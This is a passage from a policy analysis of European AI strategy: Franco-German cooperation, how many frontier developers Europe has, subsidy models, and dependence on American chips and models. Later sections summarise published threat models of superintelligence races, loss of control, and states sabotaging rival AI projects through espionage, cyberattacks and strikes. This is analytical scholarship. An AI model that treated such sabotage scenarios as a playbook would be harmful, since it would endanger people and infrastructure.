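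**The European Space Agency**, founded in 1975, has lasted far longer. Under its "fair return" rule, companies in each member state receive contracts roughly in proportion to what that state pays. This keeps governments paying, but it can send work to a less suitable company because of where it is based. France and Germany pay into the agency and still have strong national space organisations, CNES and DLR.

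Europe's experience with rockets shows the risk of relying on one joint supplier. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years late and a year after Ariane 5 retired, and Europe had to launch some of its satellites on American rockets. In 2023 the European Space Agency's member states agreed to let new launch companies compete for support. After decades of pooling, national rivals are competing again, including Germany's Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg and France's MaiaSpace.

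Germany presented Gaia-X in 2019, and France joined in 2020. The project was meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies. It began with eleven founding members from each country, then grew into a large association that also admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021. Gaia-X developed standards and labels for sharing data but did not create a common cloud provider, and OVHcloud in France and Deutsche Telekom in Germany continued to sell their own services.

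The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is the most discouraging comparison. Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel announced the Franco-German fighter project in 2017, and Spain joined later. Dassault and Airbus have argued for years about who should lead the work on the aircraft. In February 2026, with the dispute still unresolved, Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same fighter as France. France wants an aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needs neither ability. Dassault still sells the Rafale, and Airbus is a partner in the competing Eurofighter.

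The contrast between Airbus and FCAS is suggestive, though these five cases come from very different industries and cannot prove a rule. Airbus's founders were weak in the market and agreed on one aircraft and how to divide the work. The FCAS partners each have a fighter to fall back on, and they disagree about the design and who should lead.

Few of the conditions that helped Airbus exist in French and German AI. Mistral can survive without a merger, at least for now. The two countries also pay for different things. Soofi follows a proven design, SPRIND rejects such designs, and Mistral builds large open models for business customers. Germany has no equivalent of Mistral, which removes one source of rivalry, but it also means German taxpayers might have to finance a laboratory with its leadership and best-known products in Paris.

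Airbus also had much more time than a merged AI lab would. Five years passed between the 1969 agreement and the A300's first commercial flights. If the computing power used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase about 3,000 times in five years. If a merged lab took that long to deliver its first product, its original plan would be long out of date.

### What the two countries already do together

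France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. More than 900 people attended, and nearly all member states sent delegations, the two countries reported in the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Companies promised to invest over €12 billion, and Merz said the state should become an "anchor customer" for European technology, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025).

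Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, found that the most tangible result of Franco-German cooperation on show was a text editor, which she argued most Europeans might find more useful than a frontier model. She also doubted that Europe should join an American-style race, because catching up on those terms could strengthen the large American companies. The governments nevertheless declared that they wanted a "world-leading environment" for developing frontier AI, which led to the plan for a joint laboratory.

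The agreement with Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company, is more practical. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release that Germany's digital ministry published, lists four areas of work:

- software for managing public finances, staff and purchasing, with AI built in
- automatic handling of invoices and audit checks
- AI agents that help civil servants draft documents and help citizens fill in forms
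- joint laboratories and training for staff

Ministers from both countries are to chair a board that steers the work. The governments and companies planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 and to introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030. In June 2026 France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, cited the first uses as evidence that European AI could meet public administrations' needs.

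This arrangement is closer to the early Airbus than a joint laboratory would be. Each partner supplies what it already does well. Mistral provides models, and SAP provides business software and access to its customers. SAP also offers Mistral's models to private companies (SAP, 2025). Neither has to give up a competing product, which is probably why they agreed so quickly.

The Berlin summit also created a task force, which produced a joint paper on digital sovereignty on 17 June 2026. BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) includes the full text. The paper favours suppliers whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU, and accepts those from trusted partner countries under certain conditions. Mistral meets the EU headquarters test, while Cohere, which is Canadian, would probably depend on the exception for partner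 countries.

Several smaller agreements followed in 2026. According to Kaufmann, the German AI research centre DFKI and the French computer science institute Inria prepared a joint AI centre that was to begin work by the end of the year. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed in July to cooperate. Their agreement could support common standards without creating a joint AI developer.

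On the day EFAI was launched, eight large European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, also promised to speed up AI development in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, though this is a hoped-for figure and not committed funding. Macron announced the initiative with Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The companies are to work together on projects without merging.

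### Do these agreements restrict national efforts?

The joint paper on sovereignty expressly protects national efforts. It is not legally binding and does not require any state to invest. It also calls for a European digital industry based on both EU-wide programmes and "nationally-driven innovation". Germany can therefore continue SPRIND's competition, and France can keep investing in Mistral, without breaking any commitment in the paper.

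The Mistral–SAP arrangement is open to other European suppliers, so it gives neither company a formal monopoly. It could still put a German developer at a disadvantage, because switching suppliers will take time and money once ministries have connected Mistral's models to their finance and personnel systems. France gains a large customer for Mistral, while Germany gains a European supplier and more business for SAP.

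EFAI could compete more directly with national projects, because chips training EFAI's models cannot train anyone else's at the same time. It will also need researchers whom Mistral or SPRIND's teams might want to hire. If EFAI later hands a successful project to private investors, France and Germany will have to agree on where the new company has its headquarters, who may buy it and whether its model competes with Mistral's.

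## Does EU pooling reduce or add to the number of frontier developers?

Pooling will probably leave the number of European frontier developers unchanged until at least 2028. The EU has no independent frontier developer to lose if the standard is the best models in the world. It has one, Mistral, if the comparison is limited to models that anyone can download, and Mistral uses its own chips. Shared computers may help more young companies get started, but there is too little public money, spread too thinly, to keep them near the frontier.

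### What counts as an independent frontier developer?

A developer has to pass three tests:

- It trains its own general-purpose models from scratch, rather than fine-tuning someone else's.
- Its best model is within a stated distance of the leading ones.
- It controls its models' weights, has secure access to computing power, and decides for itself what to train and release.

A long rental contract can count as secure access to computing power, because otherwise OpenAI and Anthropic would fail that test. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, fails the control test because its parent company is American.

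It is harder to decide how far behind the leader a frontier developer can be. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 46. A limit of 12 points behind the leader would include Google and Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Mistral's Large 4 at 26 on a slightly revised version of the index, 32 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

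A looser test compares developers with the best model whose weights are public. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both Chinese, led that group with 32 points, so Large 4 passes with the same 12-point limit, though it may not for long. At the end of October, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once it does, Large 4 will be 20 points behind the best open model unless Mistral improves it.

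The result also depends on the version of the index. On the previous version, the preview of Large 4 scored 38, one point behind an earlier DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). On the new version, the gap to DeepSeek is six points. DeepSeek had updated its model in the meantime, and the new tests are harder and rely more on private questions, which developers cannot prepare for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

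A limit in months would be easier to understand, but the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. It also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the closed ones, which implies a pace of about 24 points a year.

### Mistral was once closer to the leaders

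Mistral's first Large model, released in February 2024, ranked third of the 43 models in Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* at its release, level with a version of GPT-4 from eight months earlier. Mistral Medium 3 ranked 25th of 115 at its release in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*. It was 14 points behind OpenAI's o3, or about a year's progress at the average pace. The comparison exaggerates the decline because Medium 3 was not meant to be Mistral's largest model, but that probably doesn't account for the whole decline.

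By a strict count, Europe could therefore have had one frontier developer in early 2024, but it has none today. Mistral fell behind because the leaders spent more, even though it was raising far more money than before and no EU rule stopped it from spending that money. Any claim that pooling made Europe lose a frontier developer has to account for this earlier loss.

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the American leaders, trailing them by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Four American companies and two Chinese ones were in the top group of a ranking based on users' votes in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Large 4 made France the third-ranked country for the strength of its models, according to Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*.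 That is a real improvement, though France is far behind the second-ranked country.

### How many does Europe have?

The main candidates in late 2026 do well on different tests:

| Developer | Own general-purpose models | Distance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Yes | Near the best open models | Own weights and data centres; shareholders' rights unclear |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Yes, small | Far | Passing to Cohere's shareholders |
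| Domyn (Italy) | Yes | Far; EUROPA model due in 2027 | Own weights and supercomputer, with heavy debt |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany) | No, image models | Not comparable | Independent company |
| AMI Labs (France) | In development | Unproven | Independent company |
| SPRIND's ten teams | In development | Unproven | Keep full ownership during the competition |
| Soofi and OpenEuroLLM | Yes | Far | Publicly funded consortia |

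Mistral passes the control test more clearly than most. It runs a European service for Large 4 without relying on other digital service providers, and its licence gives it some control over what others do with the weights. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that anyone may download, change and use the model commercially, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it as a service.

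Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, is an important developer even though it does not make language models. Its founders helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it now trains its own image models, called FLUX. It fails the test for general-purpose models, but it would belong in any count that included specialised laboratories.

The next table starts with the strictest definition and adds developers as the definition loosens.

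| Who counts | EU | EU, UK and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and within 12 points of the best model | 0 | 0 |
| Independent and within 12 points of the best downloadable model | 1 (Mistral) | 1 |
| Plus specialised laboratories | 2 (adds Black Forest Labs) | 2 |
| Plus well-funded developers that have yet to reach the frontier | 4 (adds Domyn and AMI Labs) | 6 (adds Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence) |
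| Plus SPRIND's ten teams | 10 | 16 |

The last three rows are minimums, since Europe has other specialised laboratories and start-ups. Aleph Alpha is missing because it is about to join Cohere.

Depending on the definition, Europe has anywhere from no frontier developers to 16 or more, so politicians can truthfully give very different numbers. SPRIND's goal belongs near the bottom of the table. SPRIND says it wants three companies that will be "ready to scale to frontier level", so in 2028 even its winners will still have to do the scaling, which is the most expensive step. Pooling could easily add developers to the lower rows without changing the top two.

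### A simple model of entry

A small calculation shows when a subsidy changes the number of companies. **All the amounts in it are invented.** Suppose the European market yields €6 billion a year, the companies at the frontier share it equally, and each has to spend €2.5 billion a year to stay there. Companies enter as long as they can cover their costs:

number of companies = market ÷ (cost − subsidy), rounded down

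If €6 billion is available to cover costs and each company's cost is €2.5 billion, two companies can survive without a subsidy (6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4). If each can get €0.6 billion of free computing, the cost per company falls to €1.9 billion and a third can survive (6 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 3.2).

| Market | Cost per company | Subsidy per company | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6 billion | €2.5 billion | None | 2 |
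| €6 billion | €2.5 billion | €0.6 billion | 3 |
| €6 billion | €5 billion | None | 1 |
| €6 billion | €5 billion | €0.6 billion | 1 |
| €12 billion | €5 billion | €0.6 billion | 2 |

If the cost doubles, only one company survives, with or without the subsidy. Keeping two would then take a subsidy of €2 billion each, and keeping three would take €3 billion each, a total of €9 billion, which is more than the whole market yields. Even if the market doubles along with the cost, the original subsidy is no longer enough to keep a third company. A fixed amount of public computing therefore loses its effect as frontier models get more expensive to develop.

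The number of developers also depends on who can get the subsidy. Suppose a government gives €0.6 billion to one new company and nothing to the two existing ones. The newcomer can survive with a third of the market, but the other two now lose €0.5 billion a year each, and one of them eventually leaves the market. The subsidy has then replaced one developer with another instead of adding a third. This is the best theoretical argument for open access to shared computers over support for a national champion.

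The example also leaves out the limits on public money. If the EU had only €0.6 billion, three companies would get €0.2 billion each, and the third could not survive. In the real scheme, the EU and the states would spend about €1.1 billion on computing for model builders in phase 1, based on the minimum payments and the shares in the first contracts. Over five years, that is €224 million a year. If three developers received all of it, leaving nothing for scientists and small companies, each would get €75 million a year, an eighth of the subsidy in the example.

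### What the model leaves out

The model assumes fixed costs, but in practice developers choose how much to spend. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in some industries a bigger market does not attract more companies, because the existing ones spend more on quality and newcomers have to match them. Frontier AI looks like such an industry. If all three companies in the example had to spend their €0.6 billion on training bigger models to keep their customers, the cost per company would rise to €3.1 billion and the number of companies would fall back to two, though Europe would have better models.

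European companies also compete with foreign ones for customers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at $1.27 per task, while Mistral Large 4 scores 26 at $2.06. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running cost the preview version's biggest fault, and Mistral has since halved it. Some customers will pay more for a model they can run themselves, but American prices limit how many. Free compute would help Mistral less if OpenAI cut its prices soon afterwards.

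Investors may also accept years of losses in the hope of a large profit later, which lets more companies exist for a while than the market can support.

A government that wants a domestic supplier for defence or public services may also keep alive a company that would fail commercially. If France covered Mistral's losses unconditionally, the company's survival would depend on how long French voters and EU State aid rules allowed the payments, rather than on the cost of frontier development. If Germany did the same for a German company, Europe would have two developers because two governments wanted them, and sharing computers would have little effect on the number.

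### Would France or Germany have spent the money alone?

Pooling reduces the number of developers if it takes money or researchers away from national efforts that would have produced one. The matching rule makes this a reasonable concern. Every euro a government spends on a gigafactory brings in at least some EU money, up to the limit for the site, while a euro given to a national company brings in none and may have to pass a State aid review. A finance minister with one AI budget would therefore have good reason to choose the gigafactory.

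Judging by past spending, the pledges are mostly new money. Stanford HAI counts $505 million of public AI contracts in Germany and $320 million in France from 2013 to 2024. Germany's pledge of €805 million (about $920 million) for a gigafactory is nearly twice the German total, so there was no existing spending that large for it to replace. However, the contract figures probably miss some grants and supercomputers, and spending was already rising fast. Germany committed $207 million in 2024, about 40 per cent of its total for the period. It might have spent a good part of the €805 million even without the EU scheme.

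Without the EU scheme, Germany would probably have spent the €805 million on a data centre, given the coalition's promise and the infrastructure fund it is drawing on. If the scheme replaced a purely German computing site, Germany would lose some control over who uses the chips, but Europe would not lose a developer. Europe could have lost developers if the money had come out of SPRIND's competition, because €805 million would pay the maximum prize to 30 teams. But SPRIND announced that competition ten months after InvestAI and went ahead with it while the government was preparing its gigafactory pledge.

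The case is weaker still for France. Its €100 million is 1 per cent of what Bpifrance plans to put into AI by 2029 and is meant for public services. French public bodies have increased their support for Mistral since the EU scheme began. France would very likely have backed Mistral with or without a gigafactory, and it would probably have bought some of the same public computing from a French supplier.

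Economists have studied for decades whether public research money replaces private money, without finding a single answer. *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* (2000), by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, reviewed the evidence and found that it did in about a third of the studies. The rest found no such effect, and many found that public money drew in more private money. Much depends on whether the public pays for something the company would have bought anyway. Free computing time would mostly save Mistral's shareholders money, whereas a university spin-off without a credit record has no private spending to replace.

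Competition for researchers is a more plausible way for public projects to displace private laboratories than competition for money. Both hire from the same small group, but the supply is not fixed. SPRIND's finalists include spin-offs from Oxford, ETH Zurich and the universities of Tübingen and St. Gallen, and SPRIND says some of their founders had worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face. A well-paid public project adds to the number of experienced teams if it brings people back from California, but not if it hires them from a start-up in Munich.

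Pooling could also reduce the number of frontier developers by pushing developers into one project. The gigafactory rules do not require this, but the competition that EUROPA won had a single prize, which gave entrants a reason to work together. Europe has lost little from this so far, because none of the consortium's members was close to the frontier on its own.

### Do shared facilities bring in new companies?

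Research on other shared resources suggests that they can help new companies enter a market. Abhishek Nagaraj's *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022) found that images from the US government's Landsat satellites nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries in the regions they covered. New companies gained most, and their share of discoveries rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. Large mining companies could already afford their own surveys, much as Mistral can afford its own chips.

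Unlike a satellite image, which many companies can use at once, an hour of a chip's time goes to one user, so a gigafactory that helps one new developer has less computing time left for the next.

Cloud computing is a closer comparison. When Amazon began renting out computers in 2006, software start-ups no longer had to buy their own. Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in *Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital* (2018) that investors responded by giving small amounts to many more companies and dropping most of them early. The companies that did well then needed large private investments. SPRIND's competition works in much the same way.

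Small public grants can have a large effect at that first stage. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared energy companies that narrowly won American government grants with those that narrowly lost. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, apparently because it paid for a working prototype. The much larger second grants had little effect. If AI is similar, a few million euros of computing time for a new team could matter more than a few hundred million for an established one.

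A more ambitious argument for pooling is also that Europe could, on paper, pay for many more developers at Mistral's level. 商傳媒 reports that Large 4 took about 4,000 chips and two months to train, which lowers the rough estimate of its training compute from 3×10^25 to 2×10^25 FLOP. With the 3,800 chips that Mistral mentions, two months of training takes about 14 million H100-equivalent hours, worth €28 million at €2 an hour. The public buyers' 560 million phase 1 hours for building models would cover 40 such runs.

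The gigafactories will open too late for that. They should start operating around the second half of 2028, two years after Large 4. If the computing power used to train the best open models grows fivefold a year, as it has at the frontier, an equally ranked model will by then need 25 times as much as Large 4, or about 350 million hours. The public hours, spread over seven sites and five years, would cover one such training run and part of a second.

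The existing supercomputers have not clearly added a frontier developer either. Mistral had private money and commercial chips in 2023, so it would almost certainly have started without Leonardo. Domyn is a better candidate, because the publicity from the EUROPA prize may also help it find customers, but most of its computing power is its own. If the EUROPA model comes close to the best open models in 2027, the public contribution will deserve some of the credit, but private lenders will deserve more.

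### What if the buyers mostly run existing models?

At the minimum payments, about €880 million from the first contracts goes to finished models and services over five years (€176 million a year), and none of it pays for training.

A European developer could still benefit, because it may lack customers. If gigafactories offered Large 4 or its successors to public administrations across Europe, Mistral would gain users who might stay for years, and its licence would let it charge the operators. That could do more to keep a second or third European developer in business than free training time would.

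Most of the €176 million will pay for chips, electricity and staff, so the model's developer will receive only part of it. The tender also accepts open-source models from anyone. An operator that has bid a low fixed price has a reason to use a model without a licence fee, and the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Unless the public buyers ask for European models, they could spend the whole sum without buying anything from a European developer.

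If Open Future is right that very large sites steer developers towards methods that need them, the choice of computers may also influence which kinds of developer appear. A SPRIND team that needed only a tenth of the usual computing power would gain much less from cheap chips than rivals using conventional methods. Pooled computing could then help several similar companies enter the market while making it harder for the team with the better method to compete.

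## Does it matter outside Europe how many frontier developers Europe has?

The number of frontier developers in Europe matters little to the rest of the world as long as the best of them is far behind the leaders. It would matter much more if a European developer came within a few months of the leaders, because the United States would then have reasons to obstruct that developer. The United States already has the means, since Europe's AI sites depend on American chips.

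### Why some people want fewer developers

Each additional developer makes a safety agreement harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking it. With six developers, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^6, or 74 per cent. A seventh lowers it to 70 per cent.

This calculation treats all developers alike, which probably exaggerates the effect of a European one. A laboratory in Paris or Munich would have safety and security duties under the AI Act, and its managers, staff and computers would be within reach of European regulators.

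More developers could also intensify racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race to build AI that matches or surpasses people: a rival may win, fear of losing may start a war, and hurried developers may lose control of their systems. The paper is about the United States and China, and a European company that nobody expects to win gives neither country much reason to hurry.

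A European developer close behind the Americans would have more influence. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the problem to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. If the developer stayed four months behind and released its models openly, he said, any dangerous ability would reach terrorists four months after an American laboratory created it. American companies would also have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

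The best Chinese open-weight models already have this effect, since they are about that far behind. A European model equally far behind would add little danger. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because Mistral's Large 4 is one of the strongest models in that field and anyone can download it, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

A new laboratory also gives thieves another target. This matters less for Mistral, whose finished weights are public, than for a closed developer. A European laboratory that kept a very powerful model secret would have to defend it against foreign intelligence services, which would be difficult for a young company.

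### The case for a European developer

Others worry more that a few American and Chinese companies will hold most of the power that AI brings. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They argue that countries without frontier models must either adopt foreign systems and become dependent on them, or avoid them and fall behind economically and militarily. Dependence would let the supplying country cut off access, copy sensitive data or impose worse terms of trade.

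The first danger became concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web (2026) reported. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral.

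*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the first effective use of an American "kill switch" over foreign access to AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* agreed, but considered a large or lasting cutoff of older services such as cloud hosting unlikely. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*. He thought the order might be a legitimate or excessive response to a security problem, but not a deliberate move against Europe.

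Anthropic's account fits his reading, since American customers also lost access. The suspension did not last either, and a successor, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available. But a European bank that relied on the models would have lost access whatever the motive, and Britain's alliance with the United States did not protect it.

A European developer might also give the EU more influence over the rules for AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) notes that the United States and China can shape AI governance directly because they host the leading companies. Europe relies on indirect means, mainly access to its market. These have worked fairly well so far, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The paper also suggests that Europe could develop tools for checking whether the United States and China were keeping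 an agreement. Europe doesn't need its own frontier developer to use market access or build these tools, though governments would probably understand the technology better if they had one nearby.

Most of these benefits come from the first capable developer. If Washington suspended access again, one good European model could keep public services running, and a second would be a useful backup. A third or fourth would add less, unless competition made all of them better. But each new developer increases the risks of theft and broken agreements. The argument about power is therefore a better case for one or two strong European developers than for many.

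### Is Europe too far behind for either argument?

Both arguments depend on a European developer being good enough to make a difference. Negele and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Even the Commission has described European providers as "struggling to work at the frontier" in a report to the European Parliament (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

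Some researchers conclude that Europe should compete in using frontier AI rather than building it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers (advanced countries other than the two AI superpowers) to concentrate on using it well in government and business. Leicht had argued earlier, in *Import Imperatives*, that middle powers cannot build frontier models, but that settling for weaker ones is dangerous because a country needs AI at least as good as its attackers' AI.

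Importing makes sense as long as the seller keeps selling, but the June order put that in doubt. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, which Tom Reed conducted a week after the order, Leicht said that only a frontier model of their own would fully protect middle powers. He estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build one, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. They could afford it, but he doubted that any finance ministry would agree to pay for it.

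The third view is therefore right about the present, except partly in cybersecurity. It is less useful for setting policy, because a country that waits until it needs its own model will not have time to build one.

### Would rivals sabotage a European project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how states might stop one another's most ambitious AI projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Their argument has four steps:

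1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
2. Rivals can find out about it. Satellites can see large data centres, and spies can hack the staff's phones and messages.
3. Sabotaging the project is much easier than defending it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in.
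4. Each state can therefore expect rivals to disable its project before completion, so it has little reason to try for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start by spying and secretly sabotaging training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, strike it with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree in advance on what provokes each response, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

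The theory has serious critics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), accept that sabotage could slow progress for a while but doubt that it could halt progress permanently. They also warn of military escalation, since a worried rival would have only missiles left if developers learned to keep hackers out. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. A government that overestimated a rival's project might attack it needlessly.

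Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers, but their reasoning could apply to any country because they expect sabotage if any rival thinks a project poses an unacceptable risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would explicitly permit "Protective Actions" against states developing superintelligence, even American allies in Europe. Narrowly targeted airstrikes would be a last resort.

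Europe's current plans are much too small to provoke this. Leicht's allied project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which is at least ten times the minimum computing power of all seven gigafactories combined. It would also need about fifteen times their planned funding. The gigafactories will also serve a different purpose, renting computing time to many users.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to one kind of "CERN for AI", in which a single international consortium leads the development of advanced AI. They treat it as a variant of the bid for monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an extreme version that would ban everyone outside the consortium from developing advanced AI. The EU scheme includes no such ban, so this objection does not apply to it.

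If Europe approached the frontier, the United States would have less violent ways to respond than a hostile power would. Leicht expects Washington to oppose an allied project and lists tariffs, reduced intelligence cooperation, and limits on chips and AI coding tools as possible responses. Washington would probably use these measures instead of sabotaging an ally. The deterrence argument would then apply to Europe mostly through economic pressure, and cyberattacks would be a greater danger from China or Russia.

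### One pooled project or several national ones?

A single European laboratory would be a clearer target than separate French, German and Italian projects, because a saboteur could set back the whole European effort by ruining one training run. Joint ownership might discourage an open attack such as a missile strike, which would be a hostile act against every member state, including nuclear-armed France. It would do less to discourage hackers, who can hide their identity. A project with staff from many countries would also give spies more people to recruit.

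A single European developer could also be an easier partner for foreign governments, which would have one management to negotiate with and one set of sites to inspect, while the member states watched one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secret AI projects, because countries cannot trust one another's restraint if they suspect hidden data centres. A laboratory is hard to hide from the public when several parliaments have to pay for it. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* extends the idea by proposing an international organisation to control the computers.

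A joint laboratory would be a slow partner, however, if its members had to agree unanimously. Negele and colleagues recall that Hungary alone held up an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. A French or German government with the legal power to pause a national project could promise to do so much sooner.

On balance, a pooled project seems safer for other countries than several secretive national ones, because rivals have less reason to attack a project they can inspect. This advantage depends on inspections, which nobody has yet arranged for a European frontier laboratory.

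Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and to spare the services. Gigafactories could make this difficult, because one site may train a large model while also running services for hospitals and banks, and an attack on its power supply would stop both. Dedicated training sites would be easier to inspect, but they would lose the other customers who help pay for the chips.

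Abecassis and colleagues think pooling is also the only way for middle powers to reach the frontier at a bearable cost. They consider national champions too fragmented to get there and only partly sovereign. They argue that a joint project could find the staff because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left for American laboratories years ago. A joint project would have to persuade them to move, and it would still need American chips.

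### The American hold on Europe's chips

Almost every gigafactory will rely on American processors, as Stan pointed out when the tender opened. The EU has presented this reliance as part of a good trading relationship. After the July 2025 trade deal, von der Leyen said American chips would "power our AI gigafactories" and help the United States keep its technological edge, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU to Buy AI Chips, LNG Under Trade Deal With US* (2025).

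The EU then pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security standards to keep the technology from reaching "destinations of concern" (Bermingham, in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). That would buy about 675,000 chips at the price Mistral paid for its newest ones, about €52,000 each. They would provide nearly three times the minimum computing power for all seven gigafactories combined, so the gigafactory scheme alone could not fulfil the pledge.

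Neither the US nor the EU has made a firm commitment. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* points out that the agreement names no buyers and sets no deadline. Washington promises only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports in return for European security safeguards. President Trump has also threatened to restrict chip exports to Europe.

To follow up on the deal, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says the letters are meant to give the consortia "seamless access" to hardware. They may help when chips are scarce, but they would not protect the consortia from an American export ban, which would bind all three companies.

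A Biden administration rule, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025, would have capped chip exports to most EU member states, though not to France or Germany. A similar rule today could split the pooled scheme, because French and German sites might get their chips while consortia in Poland, Portugal or Greece waited for permission.

Negele and colleagues suggest that American chip restrictions may be Europe's most acute near-term risk. A ban would stop the gigafactories from expanding to full size and leave European developers with ageing hardware while frontier training runs kept growing. Chips already in Europe would keep working, so JUPITER and Mistral's data centre would not shut down overnight.

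China is a difficult alternative supplier of hardware for the gigafactories. They may buy from Europe or "likeminded countries", and in June 2026 the Commission signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains, as EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports.

Europe has its own leverage through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands could delay new machines or refuse to service existing ones, but Negele and colleagues list several obstacles. ASML relies on an American laser division, which exposes it to American export rules. Europe depends on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. National governments mainly control exports, so the EU could not act quickly as one. If a Dutch ban slowed production in Taiwan, Europe would also have fewer chips to buy.

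*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, proposes that middle powers combine such levers to bargain for access to American models. This would cost far less than building a frontier model, but it could fail in the same way if Washington made separate deals with individual allies. European unity therefore probably matters more for negotiating over chips and access than for designing a joint model.

### What does "independent" mean?

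The table shows what American pressure could take from a European developer that trains its own models on American chips.

| American measure | What the developer keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
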